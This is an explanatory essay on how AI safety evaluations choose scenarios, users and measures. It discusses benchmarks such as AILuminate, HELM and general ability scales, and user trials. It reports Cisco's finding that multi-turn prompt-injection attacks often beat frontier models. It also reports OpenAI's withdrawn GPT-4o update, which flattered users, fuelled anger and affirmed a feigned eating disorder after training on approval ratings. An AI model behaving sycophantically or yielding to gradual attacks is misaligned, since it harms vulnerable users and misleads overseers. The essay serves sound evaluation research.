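Vidgen and colleagues tested 13 openly available models from 11 providers. Another model, LlamaGuard, classified each answer as safe or unsafe. To earn the top grade on a hazard, a model could give unsafe answers at most 0.1% of the time. The other four grades depended on how the model compared with the worst of three leading open models. Overall, five models received the worst grade, "high risk", four received "moderate" and four received "moderate-low". Most models gave unsafe answers more often to malicious and vulnerable users than to typical ones.

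LlamaGuard flagged 4.8% of the answers as unsafe, but the true share is probably much higher. People checked 660 flagged answers and found that only 54% were unsafe. They also checked 660 that LlamaGuard had passed and found that 13% were unsafe. If those rates held for all the answers, the models gave about 86,000 unsafe answers, and LlamaGuard missed roughly five out of every six. The estimate is rough because the sample was spread across models and hazards rather than drawn at random. Vidgen and colleagues considered LlamaGuard accurate enough for a trial version, but warned readers not to use the grades to judge any model's safety.

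The benchmark did not cover the painkiller question. Its self-harm category excludes accidental injury, and "specialised advice", which would have covered the question, was one of the six categories left for later. The others were privacy, intellectual property, elections, defamation and sexual content. The tests also left out the user interface and the filters and special instructions that a company might add to a model.

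Vidgen and colleagues also excluded prompts whose danger depends on who is asking, such as a question about which games 15-year-old boys like, which could come from a parent buying a present or from someone planning to abuse a child. Leaving out such prompts makes grading much easier, since three human annotators agreed on 85% of the answers they checked. But it removes the cases where context matters most. The personas therefore affect only which prompts the benchmark contains, and the evaluator never has to decide whether an answer is safe for one person and dangerous for another.

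Nor did the benchmark check whether models refuse harmless requests. A model that refused everything would have earned the top grade.

MLCommons released version 1.0 in December 2024 under the name AILuminate. It covers 12 categories of hazard, including specialised advice on subjects such as health, which now covers the painkiller question. The prompts in the earlier, first version were all public, so developers could train their models on them. AILuminate has about 24,000 prompts, and MLCommons keeps half of them secret. A French version followed in 2025. But the benchmark still tests a general chatbot one message at a time. The technology company Cisco criticised this limitation in research described in SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*.

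### Grids, occupations and staged tests

MLCommons worked on one use in depth, whereas an earlier project, HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), tried to cover as much as possible. The Stanford researchers who introduced HELM in 2022 picked scenarios largely from existing research datasets. They arranged them in a grid, with 16 core scenarios along one side and seven measures, such as accuracy, fairness and toxicity, along the other. An empty square marked a combination that nobody had tested. HELM used "scenario" in a narrower sense, specifying a task, a type of text and a language but little about the person who would rely on the answer.

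Grids also become expensive. According to Weidinger and colleagues, running HELM once on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours on high-end chips for the open ones, even though two companies let the researchers use their models for free. Each kind of context added to a grid multiplies the number of squares. Ten uses, ten languages, three personas and 13 hazards would make 3,900 squares. The first MLCommons benchmark filled 14 of them, because it tested the typical user on seven hazards, the malicious user on six and the vulnerable user on one.

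OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, uses economic statistics to choose what to test. OpenAI took the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP and selected 44 occupations from them, mostly desk jobs. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared the models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. At launch, they judged the best model's work to be as good as the expert's or better on just under half of the tasks.

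GDPval measures the quality of work rather than safety, but a safety evaluator could choose scenarios in the same way. The starting list comes from public statistics, so it depends less on what a developer imagines. However, it covers only paid work, such as a nurse writing a care plan. It leaves out a parent looking after a child at night and people who talk to a chatbot because they are lonely.

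The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a third approach with its ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) programme. For a pilot, NIST chose three tasks and invited developers to submit applications that could do them. The tasks were discussing television series without giving away the plot, planning meals and recommending places to travel. These are harmless stand-ins for riskier tasks. An application that reveals plot twists might also reveal patients' records, although that would need separate evidence. ARIA combined tests of the model, attacks by red teams and trials with ordinary users (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*).

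### Asking the people who will use it

Choong and colleagues, at NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, start by asking people in an industry what they use AI for. They interviewed 17 experts from American financial services, some from the country's five largest financial institutions. Each interview followed a worksheet covering the use, the sector, the users and others affected, the intended outcomes, the likely good and bad effects, and how to measure success.

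The experts named six main uses: defending against cyberattacks, helping programmers, gathering evidence of financial crime, reporting suspicious activity, drafting credit memos and supporting call-centre staff. The researchers then used Claude Sonnet 4 to expand these into 107 scenarios. The model first wrote titles and one-sentence descriptions, then added users, benefits, risks and measures, and finally wrote a short story and an objective for a red team. Two researchers reviewed all the output from each stage before the model began the next.

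The scenarios contain the kind of detail an evaluator needs, but nobody has shown that testing with them reveals more problems than testing with other scenarios would. Choong and colleagues have not formally tested their checklist for judging whether a scenario is ready to use. They also wrote about the same number of scenarios for each use, so the number of scenarios does not reflect how common each use is.

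All six of the experts' uses were internal, and none involved a customer talking to an AI system. The experts said repeatedly that their industry "can't get it wrong" with customers. Choong and colleagues suggest that banks may be avoiding such uses or may have been reluctant to discuss them. Either way, an evaluator who picked finance because bad advice could ruin people would have had no scenario in which a customer asks for advice.

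*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026), by Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, starts from a single organisation. The people who would decide on a system, use it or be affected by it say what matters to them. The evaluators turn these concerns into things they can observe, which they record in a Context Brief. The brief also describes how the system fits into people's work, how it might cause harm, and what is still unknown.

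Their example is an imaginary railway company that wants AI to rank job applicants, with a chatbot to answer recruiters' questions about them. Staff worry about losing skills by relying on the tool and about being blamed for its mistakes. The brief notes that recruiters short of time may simply accept the top-ranked names. The evaluators would therefore want to know how often recruiters overrule the ranking and whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application, questions that someone testing the model alone would have little reason to ask.

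Holmes and colleagues have not yet tried the method in a real organisation. They expect problems where documents are out of date, staff lack the necessary skills, or office politics affects what people are willing to say. Before release, a developer also can't do this work for customers it doesn't have. It could write a brief for an imaginary railway, as Holmes and colleagues did, but it would be guessing at the concerns that the method is meant to collect from real people.

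### How long the conversation lasts

These descriptions also need to specify how long the conversation will last. Suppose the parent asks for the safe dose of a painkiller and receives the adult limit. Two messages later, the parent mentions that the child is four. A good chatbot would then correct the dose, but the evaluator can't check for this if the test ends after the first answer.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives a question about the right dose of a drug as an example of a well-meant request that carries a high risk of accidental harm. The company recommends testing whole conversations because people often get harmful information out of a model gradually. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's warning that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth".

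Anthropic's example, according to Business Standard, is a user who wants to run a romance scam but claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, and only the whole conversation suggests that the user is looking for victims. To test such cases, Anthropic has a second AI model play the user and respond to the model being tested. If the tested model gives one inappropriate reply, it fails the entire conversation.

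Under that rule, the length of a conversation affects the score even if the user never becomes more devious. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being inappropriate, a model will fail about 5% of conversations with five replies and 18% of those with 20. A failure rate per conversation therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how long the conversations were.

Cisco's study tested 15 commercial models with about 30,000 single messages and 1,456 longer conversations, which averaged about five messages each. SC Media reports that 18% of the single-message attacks and 73% of the longer ones succeeded against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. For Amazon's Nova Micro, the figures were 65% and 31%, so which of the two models looks safer depends on the test. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) adds that success rates in the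 two tests differed by at least 15 percentage points for more than half of the models.

Length is probably only part of the explanation. An attacker with five messages could begin with the best single message, so longer attacks should succeed at least as often as short ones. Nova Micro's results suggest that the two sets of attacks also differed in what the attacker asked for or how. Cisco sells security products for AI, which gives it a reason to emphasise weaknesses in the models themselves. But the reversal is large enough to show that a developer could change which model looks safer just by choosing a different kind of test.

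Longer tests also make models harder to compare. Vidgen and colleagues used single messages partly because a user's second message depends on the model's first answer, so conversations quickly diverge. A simulated user can respond to whatever each model says, but then no two models face quite the same test. Evaluators also have to imagine how the simulated user behaves, and they may get it wrong. For example, one that always replies in full sentences and never misreads an answer would poorly represent a parent who hasn't slept.

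### Whose uses get tested

Imagined uses reflect the people who imagine them, which is an obvious weakness. Weidinger and colleagues found 83 existing evaluations of how generative AI represents or insults groups of people. About one in six tested for the same thing, links between occupation and gender. The tests for discrimination mostly covered gender and skin colour, leaving out traits such as age, religion, disability and social class. Many researchers had made similar choices without anyone deciding that these traits mattered less, and the gaps appeared only when someone put all their work together.

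Cultural assumptions can also affect how evaluators judge the answers. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) argues that benchmarks can entrench one culture's way of seeing things and push others aside. Using an AI model to draft scenarios probably doesn't solve this, because a model trained on existing text will tend to suggest uses people have already written about.

Inviting more people to choose which uses to test partly addresses this problem. Anthropic recommends involving subject experts, such as psychologists and biologists, alongside specialists in measurement. But experts know their own fields best, as the bankers' list shows, and people outside the professions can also contribute. Weidinger and colleagues support wider participation, but warn that it takes people's time and can expose them to surveillance. Some communities may reasonably prefer not to take part.

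Starting with high-risk uses has a different weakness, because it can miss ordinary uses that become harmful. Weidinger and colleagues mention the link between social media and eating disorders in teenagers, which people suspected for years before there was good evidence. Few evaluators listing dangerous uses of the internet would have started with photo sharing. Similarly, a teenager might ask a chatbot for low-calorie recipes every day for months. No single recipe is dangerous, and cooking would be near the bottom of most lists of high-risk uses.

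A developer could keep part of its testing budget for ordinary uses, perhaps chosen at random from a long list. If it spent a fifth of its tests this way, its results for the uses it already feared would be somewhat less precise, but it might find failures it didn't expect. Random choice can only pick uses that somebody has put on the list, though, and even a small share of untested use could produce more failures than all the tests found.

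Choosing which uses to test is also a value judgement. Suppose a developer can test only one more scenario. It could test a tenant asking about an eviction, where a bad answer might moderately harm many people, or a person with a rare illness asking about a drug interaction, where a bad answer might kill a few. More data would help the developer estimate how many people would be affected, but it wouldn't settle how to weigh a lost home against a lost life. MLCommons made similar judgements when it decided what its categories would cover. Its hate category leaves out attacks on people for their politics or profession, and its self-harm category leaves out fad diets. There are reasons for both exclusions, but someone who had been hurt by such an attack or diet might have chosen differently.

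Weidinger and colleagues see this as a reason to write such choices down and, for important ones, to involve the people affected. They also want legitimate institutions or fair public deliberation to determine acceptable levels of risk. That is a lot to ask of a company preparing a release, but the company could easily publish a list of the uses it considered and rejected.

### Why state a narrow claim

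A defender of the approach can accept all these criticisms and reply that every test involves a choice of uses, stated or not. A benchmark of general "safety" written by English-speaking engineers still reflects particular users and situations, but readers have to work out which ones. Vidgen and colleagues similarly say that earlier benchmarks did not explicitly take such limits into account. Their own benchmark is easy to criticise for missing the parent, the therapist and the French speaker because they listed most of what they had left out.

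This is a good reply, and stating a use also helps address Manheim's complaint that nobody has said what would count as failure. An unsafe answer is hard to define in advance for "any question" but much easier to define for an adult asking a general assistant about self-harm, and a developer could publish that definition before running the test.

But the defence works only if people remember how narrow the claim is. Vidgen and colleagues expected readers to mistake good grades for proof of safety. MLCommons therefore requires companies that publish results to name the benchmark version, and forbids them to change the model's instructions or safeguards while advertising the grade. If a company breaks these rules, MLCommons can permanently ban its system from the benchmark.

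## Predicting untested uses from measured abilities

People will use a model for things nobody tested, however carefully its developer chooses test scenarios. Evaluators can instead measure the model's general abilities, such as how well it reasons with numbers or how much medicine it knows. They could then work out which abilities a new use requires and predict whether the model will succeed at it. This works only if tests can measure something more general than performance on their own questions, and there is a well-known argument that the usual tests don't.

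### A museum of everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares "general" benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book. The museum supposedly shows everything in the whole wide world, but its rooms are an odd assortment, including one just for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

Their objection concerns construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. A maths exam written in difficult English, for example, has poor construct validity if it mostly sorts pupils by how well they read.

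A good score on a benchmark shows that a model can do the tasks in it. Whether the score also shows some wider ability depends on how the benchmark's makers picked those tasks. Raji and colleagues examined two leading benchmarks and found that their makers hadn't picked the tasks systematically, say from a theory of what understanding language involves. The categories in ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, came almost unchanged from a database of English words built for another purpose. GLUE, a test of "general language understanding", began with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues. Its makers cut these to eight or nine, largely for practical reasons such as licensing. Raji and colleagues argue that adding tasks wouldn't turn such a benchmark into a test of general ability. Their argument would apply even to a grid as wide as HELM's.

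Evaluators could learn about many uses from a limited number of tasks if they could sample those tasks at random. Pollsters can learn about a country from 1,000 randomly chosen people because they know roughly who lives there. But nobody has a list of everything people do with language, so evaluators can't draw a random sample from it.

The habits that Raji and colleagues criticised have persisted. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 12% took all their tasks from whatever datasets were easy to get, and another 27% took some. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. One example in the review reuses questions from a maths competition that bans calculators. The examiners will have chosen numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a good score would not show that a model can handle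 larger ones.

### Describing what a task demands

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues try to get around the problem by describing tasks instead of collecting more of them. They rate every question on the same 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, understanding text and working out what other people think. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as the applied sciences, which include medicine. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without requiring more skill. For example, ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one, though the arithmetic is the same. They use a separate number for how hard the answer is to guess.

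Each scale runs from 0 (the task doesn't need the ability) to 5+. As a rule of thumb, only about a tenth as many people could answer a question one level higher. On the knowledge scales, the levels above 0 correspond roughly to primary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study.

One of the paper's examples fits this rule badly. In a classic psychology puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally isn't looking, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this puzzle may be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. By the rule of thumb, only about one person in a thousand should be able to answer a level 4 question, but most children can solve this one by the time they start school. The levels may still put questions in a sensible order, but they should not be read as measurements of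 how many people can answer them. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes a way to base the levels on human test results. The method starts with questions that people have already answered, uses a language model to adjust for who took the test, estimates what share of the world's population would succeed, and converts that share into a level.

Rating thousands of questions by hand would take too long, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o do it, using a written description and three examples of each level. Five of the researchers then rated a sample of 50 questions per scale and discussed those on which they differed widely. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. This shows that GPT-4o's ratings are consistent at least with those of people who already knew what the scales were for.

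### From answers to an ability profile

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the evaluator first runs the model on all the questions. At each level of that scale, the evaluator keeps only the questions that demand no more than that level on any other scale, so that failures are less likely to come from something else. The evaluator then works out the success rate at each level and fits an S-shaped curve, which in its usual form is:

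P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Here, d is the question's demand, θ is the model's ability and a is how steeply success falls as demand rises. When demand equals ability, the chance of success is 50%. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should get about half the questions right at a demand of 4.3. If a were 1.5 (an invented figure), it would get about 88% right at a demand of 3 and 26% at a demand of 5.

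Unlike an average score, the ability doesn't depend on the mix of questions. Llama answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly. If someone added 500 copies of each of the hardest ones, that figure would drop below 40%, but Llama's success rate at each level and its ability of 4.3 would stay the same. A change in the mix is also why the invented chatbot's overall failure rate more than doubled between mixes A and B.

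Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models on 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks. Their profiles explain some puzzling scores. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a school maths benchmark, but 13.3% on the harder version of OlymMATH, though both are meant to test mathematical reasoning. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 respectively. A typical GSM8K question demands 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, while a hard OlymMATH question demands around 4 and sometimes 5.

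The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, which is now two years old and far behind the current leaders. Even so, the battery had too few level 5 questions to challenge it, and any ability above 5 is extrapolated. An earlier version of the paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), proposes a second set of descriptions, from 5 to 10+, for the hardest questions.

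### Matching a profile to the painkiller question

The table below compares an invented chatbot's abilities with the demands of three tasks. The ratings are also invented, but they use the paper's scales.

| Scale | Chatbot's ability | Stating the adult limit | Working out a child's dose from weight and bottle strength | Realising that a vague question may be about a child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
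| Applied science, including medicine | 4.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 4.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Identifying relevant information | 4.2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Modelling other minds | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The chatbot's abilities exceed every demand of the first two tasks, so it will probably succeed at both. Its ability to model other minds is a full level below what the third task demands, which gives it at most about an 18% chance of success on the same curve as before. The profile also suggests why it would fail, so its developer would know that teaching it more medicine probably wouldn't help.

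The method can save a developer from testing every use it imagines, but someone still has to imagine each use in enough detail to rate it. Someone could add the last column only because they already knew about the tired parent. A rater who saw only the words "how much is safe to take in a day?" would see a request for a simple fact and fill in the first column. The pharmacist, the parent and the person in crisis would then all get the same prediction.

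### How good the predictions are

To predict results, Zhou and colleagues train a simple statistical program for each model, using the ratings of questions the model has already attempted and whether it got them right. The program can then estimate, without running the model, its chance of answering a new question correctly.

They scored these predictions by AUROC, the probability that the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They kept whole tasks, and then whole benchmarks, out of the training data to imitate untested uses.

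| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Full text of the question, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Average meaning of the question's words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings hold up best as questions become less familiar, which matters for untested uses. However, a figure of 0.75 still means they put one pair in four in the wrong order. On new benchmarks, the figure was 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions for stronger models partly to a shortage of very hard questions. If they are right, predictions for today's models would probably be worse until someone adds harder ones.

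A second measure, calibration error, matters more for safety. It is the average gap between the predicted and actual success rates, and on new benchmarks it was about 4 percentage points. That is small when predicting whether a model can cope with a new kind of exam. But the invented chatbot failed in 39 of every 100,000 conversations in mix A, and an error of 4 percentage points is 4,000 in 100,000, about a hundred times as many. Predictions this rough can't show that failures are rare enough to be acceptable, though they can separate tasks a model usually manages from tasks it usually fails.

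The "new" benchmarks were also fairly similar to the old ones. Zhou and colleagues used only questions with an objective right answer that a program could grade, and left out tasks that need long answers or have several good ones. They then dropped about 27% of the questions they had collected, mostly because the answer key looked wrong, the question was unclear or two AI graders disagreed. They dropped a few of these because GPT-4o gave no usable rating, in some cases because OpenAI's moderation filters had flagged the question. These choices were reasonable for testing the method, but it is unknown how well it would predict performance in a conversation with a grieving person, which has no answer key, or on a safety evaluator's questions, which are the sort that filters flag.

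### What remains of the museum objection

Zhou and colleagues agree with much of what Raji and colleagues said and support it with numbers. They say a benchmark should place a wide range of demands on the abilities it is meant to measure, and only low demands on others. None of the 20 benchmarks met both requirements. MedCalcBench, for instance, is supposed to test medical calculation, but by these ratings it mainly tests whether a model can find the right details in the text it is given.

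No benchmark can contain every task, just as no museum can hold every object, but an evaluator can use these scales to rate a task that no benchmark includes. Raji and colleagues had complained that benchmark makers chose tasks without reference to any theory of ability, whereas these scales draw on research into human, animal and machine cognition.

The 18 scales don't cover images, robots or navigation, and Zhou and colleagues call them a catalogue for others to extend. The ratings can also depend on culture. One scale rates the everyday knowledge that most people in a society pick up, and the right rating depends on which society the rater has in mind. Cultural differences were one reason the human raters disagreed. Raji and colleagues describe a similar problem with ImageNet, where searching for pictures in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different images even of "spice".

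The scales may also not measure what their names suggest. The 2025 version reports that the six most useful scales predict nearly as well as all eighteen together. Good predictions therefore can't show that the other twelve measure anything real, and researchers have to establish construct validity for each scale separately.

Other researchers infer abilities from the scores of many models, looking for benchmarks on which the same models do well. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that the main "ability" these analyses identify is often just a stand-in for model size, since bigger models tend to do better at everything. Kearns's method accounts for size first, and it predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than an existing method that did not. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring each model from its own results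 alone.

### Ability and behaviour

A model that can do something well may still not do it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but favours people of a certain age or gender. It can produce the best rota, and does when the task doesn't involve age or gender, so a test of its planning ability would miss the problem. The team, which overlaps with the one behind the general scales, calls such tendencies propensities and tries to measure them in a similar way.

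More ability is never a disadvantage in the general-scales model, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. Suppose a system must choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious system takes the first and a reckless one takes the last, so only a system in between makes the best choice. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question an "ideal band" of propensity levels. They multiply two S-shaped curves, one that rises at the bottom of the band and one that falls at the top, and scale the result so that success is certain in the middle and about 50% likely at either edge.

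The researchers tested 12 models for four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering questions without knowing the answer. On six existing benchmarks, adding ratings for the last three tendencies to the ability ratings raised AUROC by 0.019 when the benchmark was new to the predictor, with gains for 10 of the 12 models. It made no clear difference on familiar benchmarks. The gain is small, as might be expected on benchmarks that weren't designed to bring out such tendencies. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by a secondary author of the general-scales paper, calls the extension from abilities to tendencies particularly exciting for AI safety.

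The researchers also gave each model instructions that pushed it towards one extreme or the other, and in most cases its measured tendency followed the instructions closely, with correlations of 0.9 or higher. A developer might therefore find that a model is sensibly cautious about medical questions, but a deployer could then make it reckless by adding a sentence telling it always to give a confident answer. This makes it harder to predict behaviour from the model alone, because a measured propensity belongs to a model under particular instructions, and the developer doesn't know what instructions later applications will contain.

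High ability can also be dangerous, so developers run separate tests for dangerous capabilities. The general scales might predict that a model can answer both a chemistry student and a poisoner, but they don't show whether it should answer each of them.

### What an error costs

Even a perfect forecast of how often a system will succeed would not show how serious its failures would be. Raji and colleagues quote the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who noted that 80% accuracy might be good enough for classifying irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom might want 99% or more. Many benchmarks average scores across tasks with such different stakes, which produces a number with no clear meaning.

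A predicted 95% chance of success would be fine for writing a cover letter but alarming for calculating a child's dose of medicine. None of the 18 scales measures how much harm a mistake would do or who might catch it.

The method could still help a developer decide which uses to examine. Rating a described task takes little effort, so a developer could rate thousands of imagined uses before release and pick out those that demand more than the model can do. Zhou and colleagues suggest using such predictions to guide red teams and to pass questions to a person when the system is likely to get them wrong. If mistakes in a use would be dangerous, a predicted failure is a good reason not to offer the product, but a predicted success is only enough to justify testing it with real people.

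## Testing for users who differ from one another

A developer that tests a model with real people has to decide which people to include, and knowing the application doesn't settle this. A firm may know exactly what its medicines chatbot is meant to do but not whether pharmacists, tired parents or people in crisis will use it. A school, by contrast, knows its pupils but not what they will ask. Identifying the users and identifying the applications are therefore separate problems.

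### How an average hides a group

In this invented example, a trial measures how often people who feel ill make the right choice about what to do, such as resting at home or calling an ambulance. Some participants use a chatbot and others don't.

| Group | Share of users | Right choice without the chatbot | Right choice with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who read easily | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| People who struggle with long text | 10% | 50% | 20% |
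| All users | 100% | 68% | 74% |

The chatbot raises the rate of correct decisions by six percentage points on average. But people who struggle with long text choose correctly less than half as often as before, even though they use the same application for the same purpose as everyone else.

The average also depends on who takes part. If more than a quarter of users struggle with long text, the chatbot makes decisions worse on average. A trial with university students and a trial at an adult literacy class could therefore produce opposite results for the same product, and both results could be accurate for the people tested.

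Reporting each group separately helps only if the evaluator knows which groups to separate. Here, a breakdown by sex would probably have put good and poor readers in both groups and shown a modest improvement for each. Averages can also hide disagreement among the people who grade a model's answers. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) argue that when demographic groups systematically disagree about how harmful something is, evaluators should treat the disagreement as information instead of noise.

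### How rarely evaluations have involved people

In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) found that fewer than 6% of evaluations took account of human interaction by December 2023. They searched academic databases, policy organisations' websites and developers' documentation for evaluations published since 2018, and asked other researchers for any they had missed. They found more than 200 and sorted them into the capability, human interaction and systemic impact layers. The search covered only English-language publications, so it would have left out companies' unpublished user studies.

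Later counts use different definitions. *Measuring What Matters: Connecting AI Ethics Evaluations to System Attributes, Hazards, and Harms* (2025) reports that about 25% of measures used in AI ethics assess how users interact with a system's output, while 57% assess the model. The 25% can't be compared directly with the 2023 share, because the review counted individual measures of AI ethics instead of safety evaluations of generative AI. Yu and colleagues examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% used single, isolated messages. Only five dealt with problems that researchers had documented elsewhere but rarely carried over into safety testing, such as greater harm to vulnerable groups.

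When people do take part, they often grade answers instead of using them. In one example from *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), Google asked experts to judge a model's answers to 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. An expert can judge whether an answer is accurate, but not whether a beginner could have followed it. Similarly, 13 of the 24 studies in *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on health information for patients, relied on small panels, typically of two to five experts.

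Other evaluations recruit people who are easier to find than the intended users. According to *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), authors, students or developers often stand in for disabled people in web accessibility research. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) notes that safety tests with human participants tend to be red-teaming exercises. Such tests reveal little about what happens when a well-meaning user misunderstands an answer.

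### Models alone and people using them

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much difference the user makes. Three doctors wrote ten medical cases, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, with options ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

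The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine being the patient. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the models.

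| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

The transcripts suggest that information got lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the person added symptoms later in only seven of those. People then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people's final choices were only slightly more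 accurate than that.

Small differences in wording also affected the advice people received. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The scoring may explain part of the gap, because listing more conditions gives a person more chances to include a relevant one, and people using models listed only 1.33 on average. But it wouldn't explain why information went missing during the conversations. The models are also more than two years old. Newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether higher benchmark scores will bring better results with real users.

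The researchers picked 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, that matched the conditions in their cases. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the matching questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded, so a developer relying on the benchmark would have had no warning of the problem.

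### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways. Automated tests of the model's personality and of abilities such as mathematics and coding generally looked good. The safety tests focused mainly on malicious users, though they also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Experts inside the company talked to the model, and some said it felt slightly off. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the existing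 version. The users given the update seemed to like it.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI therefore had to weigh its experts' unease against good test results and happy users. It decided to release the update, which it later described as "the wrong call", and finished the release on 25 April. By 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

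The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because one of its measures was users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had trained the update partly on the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on that measure. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

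Flattery also affects people differently. Someone who asks for comments on a sales pitch may just end up with a worse pitch. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it supplied. A person with a real eating disorder might have given that answer a thumbs-up.

OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". It had seen less of this a year earlier and had not treated it as a primary focus. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy, let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, and sometimes ask volunteers to try a model and comment on it before launch. Volunteers should help, but people who sign up to test software may not resemble those who turn to a chatbot in distress.

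### Small percentages of a very large user base

The percentages below are OpenAI's estimates of how many of its users show signs of serious distress, published in October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The numbers of people assume 800 million weekly users; *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025) reports more than 800 million.

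| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the numbers shouldn't be added. The numbers help explain why a small trial can miss harm to this group. If OpenAI tried an update on 10,000 typical users for a week, only about 15 would show explicit signs of suicidal planning, and their ratings would barely affect the average.

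The percentages are rough because software has to find these conversations. Suppose 1,000 people in a million are at risk, and the software finds 900 of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It would flag 999 people who are not at risk, so the measured share would be 0.19% instead of the true 0.10%. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms and that small changes in method can alter the results considerably.

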